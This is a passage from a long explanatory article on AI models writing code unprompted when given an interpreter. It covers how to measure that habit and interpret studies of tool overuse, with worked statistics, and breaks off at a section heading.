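# When AI models write code unasked: measuring, explaining and testing the habit

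## What it means for a model to write code unasked

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text one small piece (a token) at a time. When a question has numbers in it, the model will often write a short computer program and answer from the program's output, even though the user wanted only the answer. Unprompted code use means writing code for a task when neither the user nor the developer's instructions asked for it. For example, a user might ask for the annual growth rate of a company's sales, which rose from 4.2 million to 7.1 million in five years. A model can work out the right answer, about 11.1% a year, in words or in code.

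### One request, two routes

A model might work this out in words as follows. Sales grew by a factor of 7.1/4.2, or about 1.690, so the yearly factor is the number whose fifth power is 1.690. The fifth power of 1.11 is 1.685 and that of 1.12 is 1.762, so growth was a little over 11%. The model predicted every figure in that chain as text. If one product is wrong, the error carries through to the answer, and the sentence around it reads just as smoothly.

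The other route needs a code interpreter, which is a tool that runs the model's code and returns the output to the model. It also needs a harness, the software around the model that supplies instructions and tools and carries out tool calls. OpenAI's *ChatGPT plugins*, the company's 2023 announcement of its first interpreter, gives the reason: "the only thing language models can do out-of-the-box is emit text", so some other process has to act on that text. For the growth question the steps are:

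1. The harness assembles one long input. It holds the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), a description of each tool, and the user's question.
2. The model continues this text. It may write an answer straight away, or it may write a tool call, a block in a fixed format that names the tool and contains a program.
3. The harness spots the block, takes out the program and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment.
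4. The interpreter prints 0.1107, and the harness adds that output to the text.
5. The model continues from the longer text. It writes "about 11.1% a year", or it writes another tool call and the cycle repeats.

The program itself can be tiny:

```
start = 4.2
end = 7.1
years = 5
print(round((end / start) ** (1 / years) - 1, 4))
```

*Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, describes the same loop with an optional stop for the user to approve sensitive calls. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) explains that the harness lists the tools and detects the calls, while the model produces text in the right structure. The model therefore doesn't need to "have" a computer to take part in the loop.

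*PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether writing code helps a model solve school-level word problems. Codex, an OpenAI model of the time, solved 65.6% when it reasoned in text and 72.0% when it wrote a program for Python to run. When one number in each question was replaced with a random integer of up to seven digits, accuracy fell to 23.1% with text reasoning but only to 61.2% with programs. In 16 of 25 text answers examined, the reasoning was nearly identical with small and large numbers, which suggests that the main weakness was arithmetic. Current models calculate far better in text than Codex did, so these results don't show how large the gap is today.

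Code moves the risk from the arithmetic to the program itself, though. Suppose the model divides the total growth of 69% by five. The program correctly calculates 13.8%, but the answer is wrong because growth compounds. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the general point that an interpreter will run a wrong program as written, so it won't catch mistakes in turning the problem into code.

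### Four situations that people call "unprompted"

Suppose the user asks the same question and the model's answer includes a program. How much we can learn about the model from this depends on what else was in the input, and people use "unprompted" loosely for at least four setups.

Often the developer has asked for code in an instruction the user can't see. In the first sample request in OpenAI's *Code Interpreter*, the current documentation for its tool, a user wants help with 3x + 11 = 14. The system prompt casts the model as a maths tutor and tells it to "write and run code using the python tool" for maths questions. Writing a program for that equation looks odd to the user, but the model is following the developer's instructions, so strictly speaking this isn't unprompted code use.

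The case is cleaner when a developer offers a tool without comment. Google Cloud's *Execute code with the Gemini API* says that once a developer has added the code tool, "the model decides when to use it." Its example request asks for the 20th Fibonacci number and the nearest palindrome to it without mentioning code, and the model runs two programs, which print 6765 and then 6776. A few words telling the model to use the tool are enough to make the code requested. The first sample request in Anthropic's *Code execution tool* now tells Claude to use the tool to find the mean and standard deviation of the numbers from 1 to 10. The mid-2025 version of the page asked for the mean and standard deviation without mentioning the tool.

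Neutral wording is also hard to guarantee. A developer who adds Anthropic's code execution tool supplies only a type and a name. Anthropic writes the description that the model sees, which includes advice on matters such as where to save files. The company's current web search tool switches on code execution automatically, so a developer who wanted only search may also have given the model a code tool.

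Some harnesses go further and give the model a general computer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, supplied a command line, a file editor and a way to declare the task finished, then set tasks unrelated to programming. One task was to write three sentences about medieval history with the same number of characters and no words in common. The model wrote a script to count characters. Its first three sentences were 90, 95 and 91 characters long and used "the" twice, so it wrote another script that searched combinations of sentence templates and found 363 that met the requirements. In a chemistry task, a model that had only the names of compounds installed Java and a conversion library to get their molecular structures.

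These are impressive examples of code that no user requested. But the system prompt that Cheng and colleagues used encourages the model to compute with tools rather than in prose, so their results can't show what the same models would do with a general computer and no such encouragement. Code on a general-purpose system may also do little more than call other tools. If the developer allows it, Anthropic's Claude writes Python that calls the developer's other tools, such as a database query, as functions. The user asked about the database, and the program behind the answer may do little or no calculation.

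Other models write code with nothing to run it. *Spurious Rewards*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, reports this in Qwen2.5-Math, a family of mathematics models from the Chinese company Alibaba. These models reasoned in code in 65% of cases before the training that the paper studies. Given the growth question, such a model might write the four lines above and then "0.1107". That figure would be a prediction, like the figures in the prose version, and not the output of an interpreter. Setting a problem out as code could still help a model to organise it correctly.

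We learn the most about the model, rather than its instructions, when it has a tool but no encouragement to use it, or has no tool at all. If the system prompt encourages code use, a high rate of it may show only that the model follows the developer's instructions.

### A habit is a probability

A habit, in the sense needed here, is the probability that a model writes code given a task and a context:

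P(code | task, context)

Saying that a model writes code unasked does not imply that it wants to. The model's context includes the system prompt, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the harness settings. Models usually pick each token by a weighted random draw, so the same request can produce a program in one run and prose in the next, even when nothing has changed.

The rule for picking tokens can also affect how often a model uses tools. In *Toolformer*, Schick, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) trained an early tool-using model. During tests, they let it begin a tool call whenever the marker that opens one was among the ten most likely next tokens, whereas the ordinary rule would have required it to be the most likely. They did this to increase tool use, without changing the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

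One striking transcript therefore establishes little. Suppose a model writes code for the growth question in one run out of twenty. Someone who tries the question twenty times has a 64% chance of seeing at least one program, and people will share that run. The transcript proves that the probability is above zero, but it doesn't show whether it is 5% or 95%, or what the model would do with a different question or system prompt.

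Transcripts can also omit code that ran. In the first example in Qwen's *Code interpreter*, the documentation for Alibaba's tool, the user asks for 12 to the power of 3 with the interpreter switched on. The printed answer shows 12 × 12 × 12 as ordinary arithmetic, so it's unclear whether any code ran. One of Qwen's three interfaces doesn't return the executed code at all.

Whether a model writes code depends on the task as much as the context. According to Anthropic, Claude runs code for non-trivial maths, data analysis and simulation, and answers directly for simple arithmetic, well-known facts and easy unit conversions. Anthropic advises developers to ask for code explicitly when a request is borderline. Claude would probably run code for a fifth root, but Anthropic's list describes what developers should expect and contains no measurements. Models also differ. *From Proof to Program* (2025)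 found that, on a set of maths problems designed to encourage code, Claude Opus 4 called the interpreter 99.8% of the time and GPT-5 73.7%.

### How training sets the probability

Work on this habit often discusses three kinds of training. The first and by far the largest is pretraining, in which the model adjusts its weights to predict each next token in an enormous collection of text. The collection includes program files, tutorials and forum threads, and in some of these people answer questions about compound growth with a line of Python. A model that learns to predict such pages well picks up some tendency to continue a question with code, even before anyone tells it about a tool.

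Fine-tuning on examples uses the same prediction exercise on a much smaller, chosen set of texts. If those texts show an assistant calling an interpreter for fifth roots and answering small sums directly, the model learns to imitate when the calls are made as well as how they are written. People can write such examples by hand, but Schick and colleagues found a way to produce them automatically. They had a language model insert possible tool calls into ordinary web text, ran the calls, and kept a call only if including its result made the following words easier to predict, by a set margin, than both making no call and making the call without seeing its result. One of their examples is a sentence in which 400 of 1,400 participants, "or 29%", passed a test. A calculator call for 400/1400 just before the percentage returns 0.29, which makes the next words much easier to predict.

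Reinforcement learning with a checkable reward uses attempts instead of examples. The model tries a problem many times, a checker compares each final answer with the known solution, and training makes successful attempts more probable and failed ones less so. Cheng and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, an outcome-only reward, in which the reward for the entire attempt, including tool calls, depends only on whether the final output is correct. If attempts at the growth question succeed seven times in ten in prose and nine times in ten with code, training will tend to push the model towards code, even though the reward has no term for code and nobody decided that the model should write more of it.

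### From prompting trick to trained behaviour

Program-aided prompting, which Gao and colleagues introduced in November 2022, left the model no real choice about writing code, because the prompt usually held three to six worked examples, all solved in Python, and the model continued the pattern. In February 2023, Toolformer trained a model with 6.7 billion parameters (weights) to choose when to call a calculator, a search engine, a calendar, a translator or a question-answering system. OpenAI announced a Python interpreter for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023), and it reached paying subscribers that July (Datanami, *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’*, 2023). The software developer Simon Willison called it a "mode" of ChatGPT that summer, and somebody who had switched to a mode named Code Interpreter had more or less asked for code.

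That changed with models whose training covered the decision itself. In April 2025 OpenAI (2025) released o3 and o4-mini and said that reinforcement learning had taught them both how to use tools and "to reason about when to use them". According to their system card, both models could run Python during their chain of thought, the working that comes before the answer. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) likewise treats reinforcement learning as the latest stage of a line of work that began with program-aided prompting. The tools also became more capable over the same period. Claude's app could run only JavaScript in the user's browser until September 2025, when it gained a server-side container with a command line, which Willison (2025) explored in *My review of Claude’s new Code Interpreter*. In 2026 Willison reported that ChatGPT's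 containers could run shell commands and install packages, and by July one of its modes had given them internet access. A user who types the growth question into that mode is giving the model a general-purpose computer, probably without realizing it.

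## Measuring how often a model writes code

Suppose a company gives its finance staff a model with a code interpreter and wants to know how often the model writes code unasked. The company needs to estimate P(code | task, context), averaged over the tasks its staff bring, with the context held fixed. Most of the work is routine record-keeping, but a few easy mistakes can change the estimate by tens of percentage points.

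### Tasks, tool and instructions

The tasks should come from real use, because the rate depends heavily on the task. *Diagram-MMU* (2026), a benchmark of scientific diagrams, gave six models a tool for looking up documentation. The models used it on 0.2% to 96.5% of questions, depending on the model and the kind of task. A random sample of 200 requests from last month's logs gives a rate that applies to this company, which a set of competition problems would not.

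Some sampled requests will ask for code outright, so they can't be used to measure unprompted use. Others will ask for a graph or a data file, which OpenAI lists among the things its interpreter is for. These need a separate count because the model may be unable to fulfil them in prose.

Next, the company fixes the tool, including its name, description, calling format, installed packages and time limit. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons*, show how much the description alone can matter. They gave open models small purpose-built tools for chemistry questions, such as one that counts the heavy atoms in a molecule. Phi-4 called a tool in 50% of runs with one description and in 94% with another description of the same tools.

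Two colleagues who both test "Claude with code" could also be testing different tools without noticing, because their product settings differ. In September 2025, Willison found separate switches in Claude's settings for an older analysis tool and a newer file-creation tool. Turning on either one turned off the other.

Each task then runs under three sets of instructions, with the user's request unchanged word for word:

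- **Neutral:** the system prompt says nothing about tools or code.
- **Encouraging:** "Use Python whenever it could make the answer more reliable."
- **Discouraging:** "Answer directly. Use Python only if you cannot answer without it."

The company wants the neutral rate, and the other two rates help interpret it. A neutral rate of 5% might mean that the model defaults to prose, or that something in the set-up stops it from calling the tool at all. An encouraged rate of 90% would rule out the second explanation. An earlier version of the test in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026), a paper on small models, had a faulty set-up. It left out the system text that had accompanied every tool call in the model's training examples, which could have produced false zeros.

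Small changes in neutral wording can also change the rate a lot. None of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's five wordings mentioned tools, yet Qwen2.5-72B made a call in at most 3% of runs when the instruction asked for only the answer, and in at least 61% under the others. The wordings that produced the most calls differed between models, so no single phrasing is reliable for all of them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski recommend reporting call frequency under several wordings. For the company, this means writing two or three neutral prompts and reporting the range.

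### Repeats and logs

The same request can produce code once and prose the next time, so each task needs several runs in fresh conversations, with the product's usual randomness settings. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* sets the randomness to zero, which makes sense for checking whether a model can produce a valid call at all but would be misleading for measuring a rate. A model that usually writes code 40% of the time on every task could come out at 0%, because prose is always the more likely choice.

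The count should come from execution logs, since answers can leave out code that ran. OpenAI's API records each use of the interpreter as a separate `code_interpreter_call` item in the output the developer receives. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* counts a call only if it has the correct structure, so a sentence that only names the tool doesn't count. Code that appears in an answer but was never sent to an interpreter gets its own column.

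Logs should also keep the code itself. *Code4Scene* (2026) tested models on building 3D scenes with Python. On 16 tasks, a Gemini model submitted 832 Python requests, of which 384 contained code that the researchers could parse. OpenAI's Astra submitted 884, of which 883 contained parseable code. Counting only submissions would make the two models look alike. Nobody can read every log from thousands of runs, but researchers can do much of the work with plain text search. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that uses ordinary database queries to find tool names and error messages across millions of steps.

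If the comparison includes runs without a code tool, their logs need checking too, because Anthropic's web search tool switches on code execution automatically.

Papers often report the number of calls per task but not the share of tasks on which the model writes any code. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) counted 864 calls by a small Qwen model on 750 easy tasks. That could mean about one call on nearly every task, or six calls on a fifth of them and none on the rest. *Diagram-MMU* avoids this ambiguity by reporting the share of questions with at least one call, the calls per question, and the calls per question among those that had any. *OpenVLHarness* (2026) does much the same for image questions. GPT-6 Astra averaged 1.80 tool calls per question and answered 2.6% of questions without any, so it used tools on almost every question but made few calls on average.

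None of these counts measures whether the code was worth writing. *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026) reports its tool-use rate alongside the share of correct answers because a model can make a needless call and still be right, or skip the tool and be wrong. Judging whether the code was needed and whether it helped requires further comparisons.

### How certain is 82%?

Say the company runs 200 different tasks once each under neutral instructions, and the logs show code in 164 of them. The code-use rate is 164/200, or 82%. Another draw of 200 tasks would give a slightly different figure, and a confidence interval expresses how different it might be. The Wilson method, a standard choice for proportions, gives the ends of the interval as

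```
( p + z²/2n ± z·√( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )
```

where p is the observed share, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.82 and n = 200 the interval is about 76% to 87%. If the company repeated the whole exercise many times, roughly 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true rate.

The formula assumes that the 200 results are independent. Now suppose that the company had instead taken 20 tasks and run each ten times. It would still have 200 runs, and perhaps still 164 with code, but ten runs of one question mostly repeat the same information. In the extreme case, where a model always writes code for some tasks and never for others, the nine extra runs add nothing and the real sample size is 20. A common correction covers the cases in between:

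```
effective n = n / ( 1 + (m − 1)·ρ )
```

Here m is the number of runs per task, and ρ measures how alike the runs of one task are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different tasks) to 1 (identical). With ten runs per task and ρ = 0.5, the 200 runs give about as much information as 36 independent runs, and the interval widens to roughly 67% to 91%.

*Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) provides a real example, although it measured correct answers, not code use. Its best agent got 18 of 24 runs right, with a reported Wilson interval of 55% to 88%. But the 24 runs were eight questions asked three times each, and the agent got two questions wrong all three times and the other six right every time. In effect it got six of eight questions right, for which the same formula gives a wider interval of 41% to 93%.

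The safest way to calculate a confidence interval is to resample whole tasks. A program draws tasks at random with replacement, keeping all the runs of each task together, calculates the rate, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The interval is the middle 95% of the results. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski resample their questions in this way. With a fixed budget, adding tasks usually makes the estimate of the overall rate more precise than adding runs of the same tasks does. Repeated runs are still useful because they show whether a user who asks the same thing twice will get the same kind of response.

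### When a vendor's prompt looks like a habit

A vendor's hidden instructions, like a developer's, can encourage a model to write code. Researchers may then wrongly attribute the vendor's "neutral" rate to training, even if they measured it carefully.

This can happen even through a developer interface, where the developer seems to control the whole input. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a model*, the company builds a system prompt whenever a request includes tools. It combines the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own system prompt, and Anthropic designed it to instruct the model to use the tools. When a request includes tools, the model therefore receives a system prompt even if the developer didn't write one.

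Chat apps are less transparent still. Willison (2025) explains in *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* that Anthropic publishes most of the prompts for its chat models, but that the public knew the tool prompts for Claude 4 only from leaks. The tool prompts matter most here. The published prompt for the newer Claude Fable 5.1 also seems to leave them out. Willison asked that model about a passage missing from the published prompt, and according to its reply, blocks for web search, file creation and other features follow the published core. A model's account of its own prompt is weak evidence, though this one fits the earlier leaks.

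Hidden prompts also change. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, compares a leaked copy of the prompt with an earlier version and describes both models and products as constantly changing. If code use rises sharply after an upgrade, the cause could as easily be the new prompt as the new weights.

Vendors' public documentation gives some guidance on when to expect code. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* says that by default Claude decides at each turn whether to call a tool. It calls one when the request matches what the tool's description offers and the answer isn't already in the conversation, and it responds directly for stable knowledge, creative tasks and conversation. Developers can shift this boundary through the system prompt. Anthropic's code documentation is consistent with this but more specific, separating non-trivial maths from simple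 arithmetic.

OpenAI says its Python tool is for solving complex problems in data analysis, coding and maths. The listed uses include processing files, and cropping or rotating images to inspect them. One sample request is to calculate 4 × 3.82 followed by two square roots, and it uses a setting that requires a tool call. A developer who copied that setting into a test would record a rate of 100% whatever the model's habit was. Neither vendor's documentation gives a measured rate.

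This may not matter much to the company with the finance staff. It is buying the model together with the vendor's prompt, so it needs the combined rate, labelled with the product and the date. A researcher who wants to know what training did needs more control. Open-weight models are better for this because the researcher can see and set every token of the input. With a closed model, the researcher can run the same tasks through the app and the developer interface to get a rough idea of how much the app's prompt and tools contribute.

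### *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*

In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) measured tool calls across 16 models that were free to call a tool or not. The only tool was a sandboxed Python interpreter, so the results bear directly on code use. The questions came from the 1,319 school-level word problems in the GSM8K test set and the 60 problems in the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong high-school mathematicians.

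Each model first answered every question eight times without the interpreter. A question counted as easy for a model if the model answered it correctly at least half the time, and as hard otherwise. The model then answered each question eight more times with the interpreter available. The table gives the GSM8K results for the six models that Zeng and colleagues accessed through vendors' interfaces. The last column combines the easy and hard questions, weighted by the number of each.

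| Model | Calls per question, easy / hard | Accuracy on easy, without → with tool | Accuracy on hard, without → with tool | Accuracy on all, without → with tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM-4.6 | 0.09 / 0.10 | 95.2% → 90.2% | 26.1% → 54.5% | 89.2% → 87.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 / 0.20 | 99.3% → 95.0% | 11.2% → 17.0% | 95.3% → 91.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.44 / 0.33 | 71.0% → 72.8% | 23.4% → 68.5% | 36.4% → 69.7% |
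| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 96.4% → 79.7% | 16.9% → 52.8% | 85.5% → 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.86 / 0.88 | 98.0% → 86.5% | 11.9% → 62.9% | 85.2% → 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.98 / 1.26 | 99.3% → 94.2% | 9.0% → 20.1% | 96.3% → 91.8% |

The models differ about tenfold in how often they call the interpreter on easy questions, and for most of them the number of calls changes little with difficulty. These figures are calls per question, so they don't show the share of questions on which a model used code. Gemini's 0.86, for example, could be one call on 86% of questions or two calls on 43%.

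The paper's headline figure of 0.93 unnecessary calls per easy question is the average of three group averages: 0.53 for the six models in the table, 1.42 for four models trained by reinforcement learning to use tools, and 0.86 for six general open models. The plain average over the 16 models is 0.87. One model, ReTool-32B, made 3.09 calls per easy question, which raises both averages. It also accounts for the paper's finding that the reinforcement-trained group calls tools 65% more than the open group. The other three reinforcement-trained models average 0.87, almost the same as the open models.

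Average accuracy on easy questions fell with the tool in every group, by 6.8 points for the models in the table, 3.3 for the reinforcement-trained models and 14.5 for the open ones. Two Llama models account for most of the drop among the open models. The smaller one fell from 89% to 39%, and both also did worse on hard questions, so they probably couldn't operate the tool properly. The four Qwen models in that group lost 2.5 points on average. On hard questions, average accuracy rose by 29.6, 10.8 and 1.5 points in the three groups, respectively.

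Difficulty does seem to matter on much harder problems. Gemini made 1.92 calls per question on the AIME problems it usually got right without the tool and 3.76 on the others. DeepSeek-V3.2 made 3.12 and 5.50 respectively. GSM8K may be too easy to show the pattern. When a strong model keeps failing a school-level question, the cause may be ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key, which Python can't fix.

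### Does the fall in accuracy survive scrutiny?

The design is vulnerable to regression to the mean because Zeng and colleagues sorted the questions by the same eight no-tool answers that they then used as the baseline. Some questions landed in the easy group partly by luck, and their scores would tend to fall on any second attempt. Scores on unlucky questions in the hard group would tend to rise.

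If a model gets a question right 60% of the time without a tool, it has about an 83% chance of getting at least four out of eight attempts right, in which case the question counts as easy. Its average score is 66% when the question counts as easy and 33% when it counts as hard. If the model then answers the question again, still without a tool, it will average 60%. Its score would therefore appear to fall by 6 points on an easy question or rise by 27 points on a hard one.

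However, regression to the mean only shifts points between the two groups. It doesn't change the expected score over all the questions, so we can use the overall score to check whether accuracy really fell with the tool. Zeng and colleagues report the group sizes for 15 of the 16 models. Accuracy over all of GSM8K fell with the tool for 13 of those 15, all except Claude Haiku 4.5 and SimpleTIR-7B.

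The sorting also can't explain much of the fall for GPT-5.2. Even if its 59 hard questions would have risen from 11% to 50% on a fresh no-tool run, which is a generous assumption, the balancing fall on its 1,260 easy questions would be under 2 points. The actual fall was 4.3 points. The gains on hard questions are less certain, because the hard groups are small and a few questions that scored low by chance can change the result a lot. A fresh set of no-tool answers would settle the matter if the first eight were used to sort the questions and the next eight were used as the baseline.

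It is less clear whether the calls themselves lowered accuracy. GPT-5.2 made 0.10 calls per easy question, so at most a tenth of its runs included any code. Those runs could explain the whole fall only if calling the tool lowered their accuracy by more than 40 percentage points. For GLM-4.6, the effect would have to be even larger. Something else in the tool condition, such as the extra instructions or the answer format, seems more likely to have lowered accuracy. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski similarly found that most models they tested did worse on maths and table questions with tools than when reasoning without them. Accuracy fell by similar amounts when every tool returned only "no information".

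A few rows look more like faults in the set-up than facts about the models. Claude Haiku 4.5 got only 36% of GSM8K right without the tool, far below much smaller models in the same study. GPT-5.2's accuracy on the AIME problems fell from 99.8% in prose to 52.3% with access to Python. Scoring errors, cut-off answers or failed calls could produce numbers like these, so I wouldn't use this study to rank the vendors' models.

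### What the model could have answered alone

Eight answers give only a rough estimate of how well a model does on a question without the tool, so Zeng and colleagues took 1,024 answers to each question without it and used the share that were correct. For a question with a true rate of 50%, the typical error of this share is about 1.6 points, compared with 18 for eight answers. They sorted the questions into 11 bins by this share, then compared the bins with eight runs in which the tool was available. Because the sorting has so little noise, regression to the mean can have little effect on the comparison.

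The pattern held, with Qwen3-8B still averaging 2.2 calls per question where the tool-free share was above 0.9. Using tools tended to lower its accuracy once the share passed about 0.8. Tool use helped Qwen3-8B most on questions it got right 20% to 40% of the time without the tool. Qwen3-8B and Gemini often made no call on questions below 20%, where they most needed help. Some bins for other models held five or fewer questions, so small bumps in the curves mean little.

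In the first experiment, Qwen3-8B made 0.56 calls per easy GSM8K question. In the second, where nearly all the questions also come from GSM8K, the figure is about four times as high. The paper doesn't explain the difference. It could come from a different prompt or a different way of counting calls, which is a good reason to publish the prompt and the counting method with any rate.

Zeng and colleagues call the pattern a "knowledge epistemic illusion", meaning that models misjudge what they know. In their data, models' tool calls don't correspond to what they can answer alone. The same result would appear if a model routinely used Python for anything that looks like maths, without estimating its own accuracy, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two explanations.

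### Two ways of training the calls away

The paper's first remedy is a form of direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of responses to make the preferred one more likely. Each pair contained a preferred correct solution with few calls, usually none or one, and a solution to the same problem with too many. Calls fell by 22.7% for Qwen3-8B and by 82.8% for ReTool-32B, and the paper reports accuracy gains of 1% and 3%. ReTool-32B's reduction was mostly on easy questions. It went from 2.5 calls to 0.5 on GSM8K, but only from 3.1 to 2.5 on the 2025 AIME problems. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose on GSM8K but fell from 43% to 33% on the 2024 AIME problems, though that drop could be chance because there were only 30 problems.

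The second remedy changes the reward in reinforcement learning. With an outcome-only reward, the calls that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model made on AIME problems rose from 2.2 to 6.8 per question over the course of training. Zeng and colleagues explain this with a simple condition. A call is worthwhile when

```
P(correct with tool) − P(correct without tool)  >  (λ/R) × extra cost of the call
```

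where R is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the weight that training puts on cost. An outcome-only reward sets λ to zero, so any gain in accuracy, however tiny, justifies a call. Their alternative pays +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and takes 0.05 off a correct answer for each call. If a model is right 90% of the time in prose, one call then pays only if it raises that to more than about 92.3%.

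Continuing the training with this reward cut average calls over the three test sets from 5.1 to 1.7 for the 7-billion-parameter model (down 66.7%) and from 2.8 to 1.1 for a 32-billion-parameter one (down 60.7%). Average accuracy fell by 1.1 points for the smaller model and rose slightly for the larger. The drop in calls is better evidence about the cause than the comparison between groups of models, because the same models changed when the reward did. The accuracy results also suggest that many of the extra calls helped little.

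### Rates for newer models

*E-Bench* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring a code-use rate for more recent models. It simulates a game, a music service and a meeting planner, and sets 323 tasks such as finding a free slot for four colleagues and booking the smallest suitable room. In one version of the test, models could either write Python that called the product's functions or call those functions directly. Each model tried each task three times, and Zheng and colleagues recorded whether it used code in all, some or none of the runs.

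Gemini 3.5 Flash used code in all three runs of every task. Claude Opus 4.8 used code in all three runs on 99% of tasks, Grok 4.5 on 95% and Kimi K3 on 94%. GPT-5.5 used code in at least one run of every task. Other models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, were much more mixed on the same tasks.

However, these tasks are well suited to a program, because they require 25 database changes on average and one script can replace dozens of separate calls. With code available, the average number of calls per task fell from about 60 to 16. A model that writes scripts for all of these tasks might still answer the growth-rate question in prose.

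No one seems to have published how often the newest Claude, GPT and Gemini models use code on ordinary questions under neutral instructions. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) comes closest for Claude and GPT, but it reports only differences in the number of calls between models, not how many tasks involved code. On 151 tasks that three GPT-6-series models all solved, GPT-6 Astra made 0.83 more Python calls per task than GPT-6.1 Terra, but 1.21 fewer calls to the command line, which can also run code. On 91 tasks that three Claude models all solved, Opus 5.5 made 2.52 fewer Python calls per task than Haiku 5.5.

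Anyone who needs the rate for a current model will have to measure it. With 200 tasks, three sets of instructions and five repeats of each combination, that takes 3,000 runs.

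## Judging whether the model writes code when it helps

A code-use rate of 82% doesn't show whether the finance staff get better answers. To find out, the company has to compare results on the same tasks with and without code.

### Need and utility

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, propose a test that works for any tool. Each task runs under three conditions:

- **No tool:** the model answers on its own.
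- **Tool always used:** the harness requires a call, but the model still writes what goes into it.
- **Model decides:** the tool is available, and the model may call it or not.

Comparing "no tool" with "always" gives two quantities for each task:

```
need    = 1 if the score without the tool is too low, otherwise 0
utility = score with the tool − score without it
```

When answers are either right or wrong, a task has need if the model gets it wrong without the tool, and its utility is +1, 0 or −1. A task with positive utility always has need, since no tool improves an answer that is already right, but a task can have need and no utility because the model may fail with the tool too. Need depends only on the model and the task, while utility also depends on what the tool returns and how the model uses it. The logs from "model decides" show whether the model made its calls on tasks with positive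 utility.

A model forced to write code may write useless code, such as a program that only prints a guess. Utility therefore measures the benefit of the programs this model writes, which may be much smaller than the benefit of a good program.

### A worked example

Suppose the company runs 1,000 tasks under all three conditions. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume for now that each task has one fixed outcome when the model uses code and one fixed, possibly different, outcome when it doesn't.

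| Without code | With code | Tasks | Model writes code on | Right when the model decides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right | Right | 650 | 360 | 650 |
| Wrong | Right | 150 | 120 | 120 |
| Right | Wrong | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 150 | 90 | 0 |
| | Total | 1,000 | 600 | 790 |

A model that never used code would get 700 tasks right, and one that always used it would get 800. A model that chose perfectly would get 850, because it would use code only on the 150 tasks that need it. The model gets 790 when it chooses for itself.

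Only 120 of the model's 600 calls (20%) change a wrong answer to a right one. Another 450 change nothing, and 30 turn a right answer into a wrong one. But the model writes code on 120 (80%) of the 150 tasks where code would correct the answer. Reporting only one of these percentages could make the same model look wasteful or excellent, depending on which was chosen.

A model that wrote code on a random 60% of tasks would get 760 right on average. The actual model writes code equally often and gets 30 more right than that, but 60 fewer than it would if it always chose correctly whether to write code.

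### When calls cost something

On accuracy alone, the company should make the model use code every time. That can change once calls have a cost. If a right answer is worth 1 and each call costs c, the policies are worth:

```
never:          700
always:         800 − 1000c
model decides:  790 − 600c
perfect choice: 850 − 150c
```

| Cost of a call | Never | Always | Model decides | Perfect choice |
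| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 700 | 800 | 790 | 850 |
| 0.05 | 700 | 750 | 760 | 842.5 |
| 0.20 | 700 | 600 | 670 | 820 |

Always using code is the best practical policy while a call costs less than 2.5% of the value of a right answer. Between 2.5% and 15%, it's better to let the model decide, and above 15% it's better for the company to switch the tool off. If a right answer is worth five dollars and a call costs a cent, the 480 calls that don't turn a wrong answer into a right one are a minor expense. They matter more when a user is waiting or when each task takes ten calls.

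Writing code can save tokens. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) reports that tools raised total token use by up to about 35% for models with 4 billion parameters, but that models with 30 billion often used fewer tokens with tools, because a short program replaced a long written calculation. Running the code took less than a second, so nearly all the waiting time came from the model itself. When code saves tokens, it can be worth using even on tasks the model would get right without it.

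Models don't reliably take costs into account by themselves. When Wu and colleagues gave models a price per web search and told them how many searches they had left, most searched less as the price rose but still overspent. When the models had to work out how many were left themselves, none kept to the budget.

### Luck can look like need

Outcomes vary between runs, which can make code seem needed and useful when it isn't. Suppose a model has a 70% chance of getting any task right, with or without code. With one run per condition, 21% of tasks will come out wrong without code and right with it, and another 21% will come out the other way round. "Perfect choice" will appear to score 91%, although the model's chance of success is 70% whichever option it chooses.

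The remedy is to run each condition several times and define a task's utility as the gain in the probability of a right answer, which Zeng and colleagues weigh against the cost of a call. This takes many runs, because even with eight per condition, the typical error on the difference for a single task is about 25 percentage points if the model is right half the time. The company will learn more by comparing groups of tasks, such as all the currency conversions, than by classifying each task. If it groups tasks by their results, it needs fresh runs to score them, for the same reason as in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*.

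Small gaps between policies are also suspect. In the worked example, "always" beats "model decides" by 800 to 790. The two differ on only 50 tasks, where "always" gets 30 right and "model decides" gets 20. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about one time in five, so this result is weak grounds for forcing the model to use code.

### *To Call or Not to Call*

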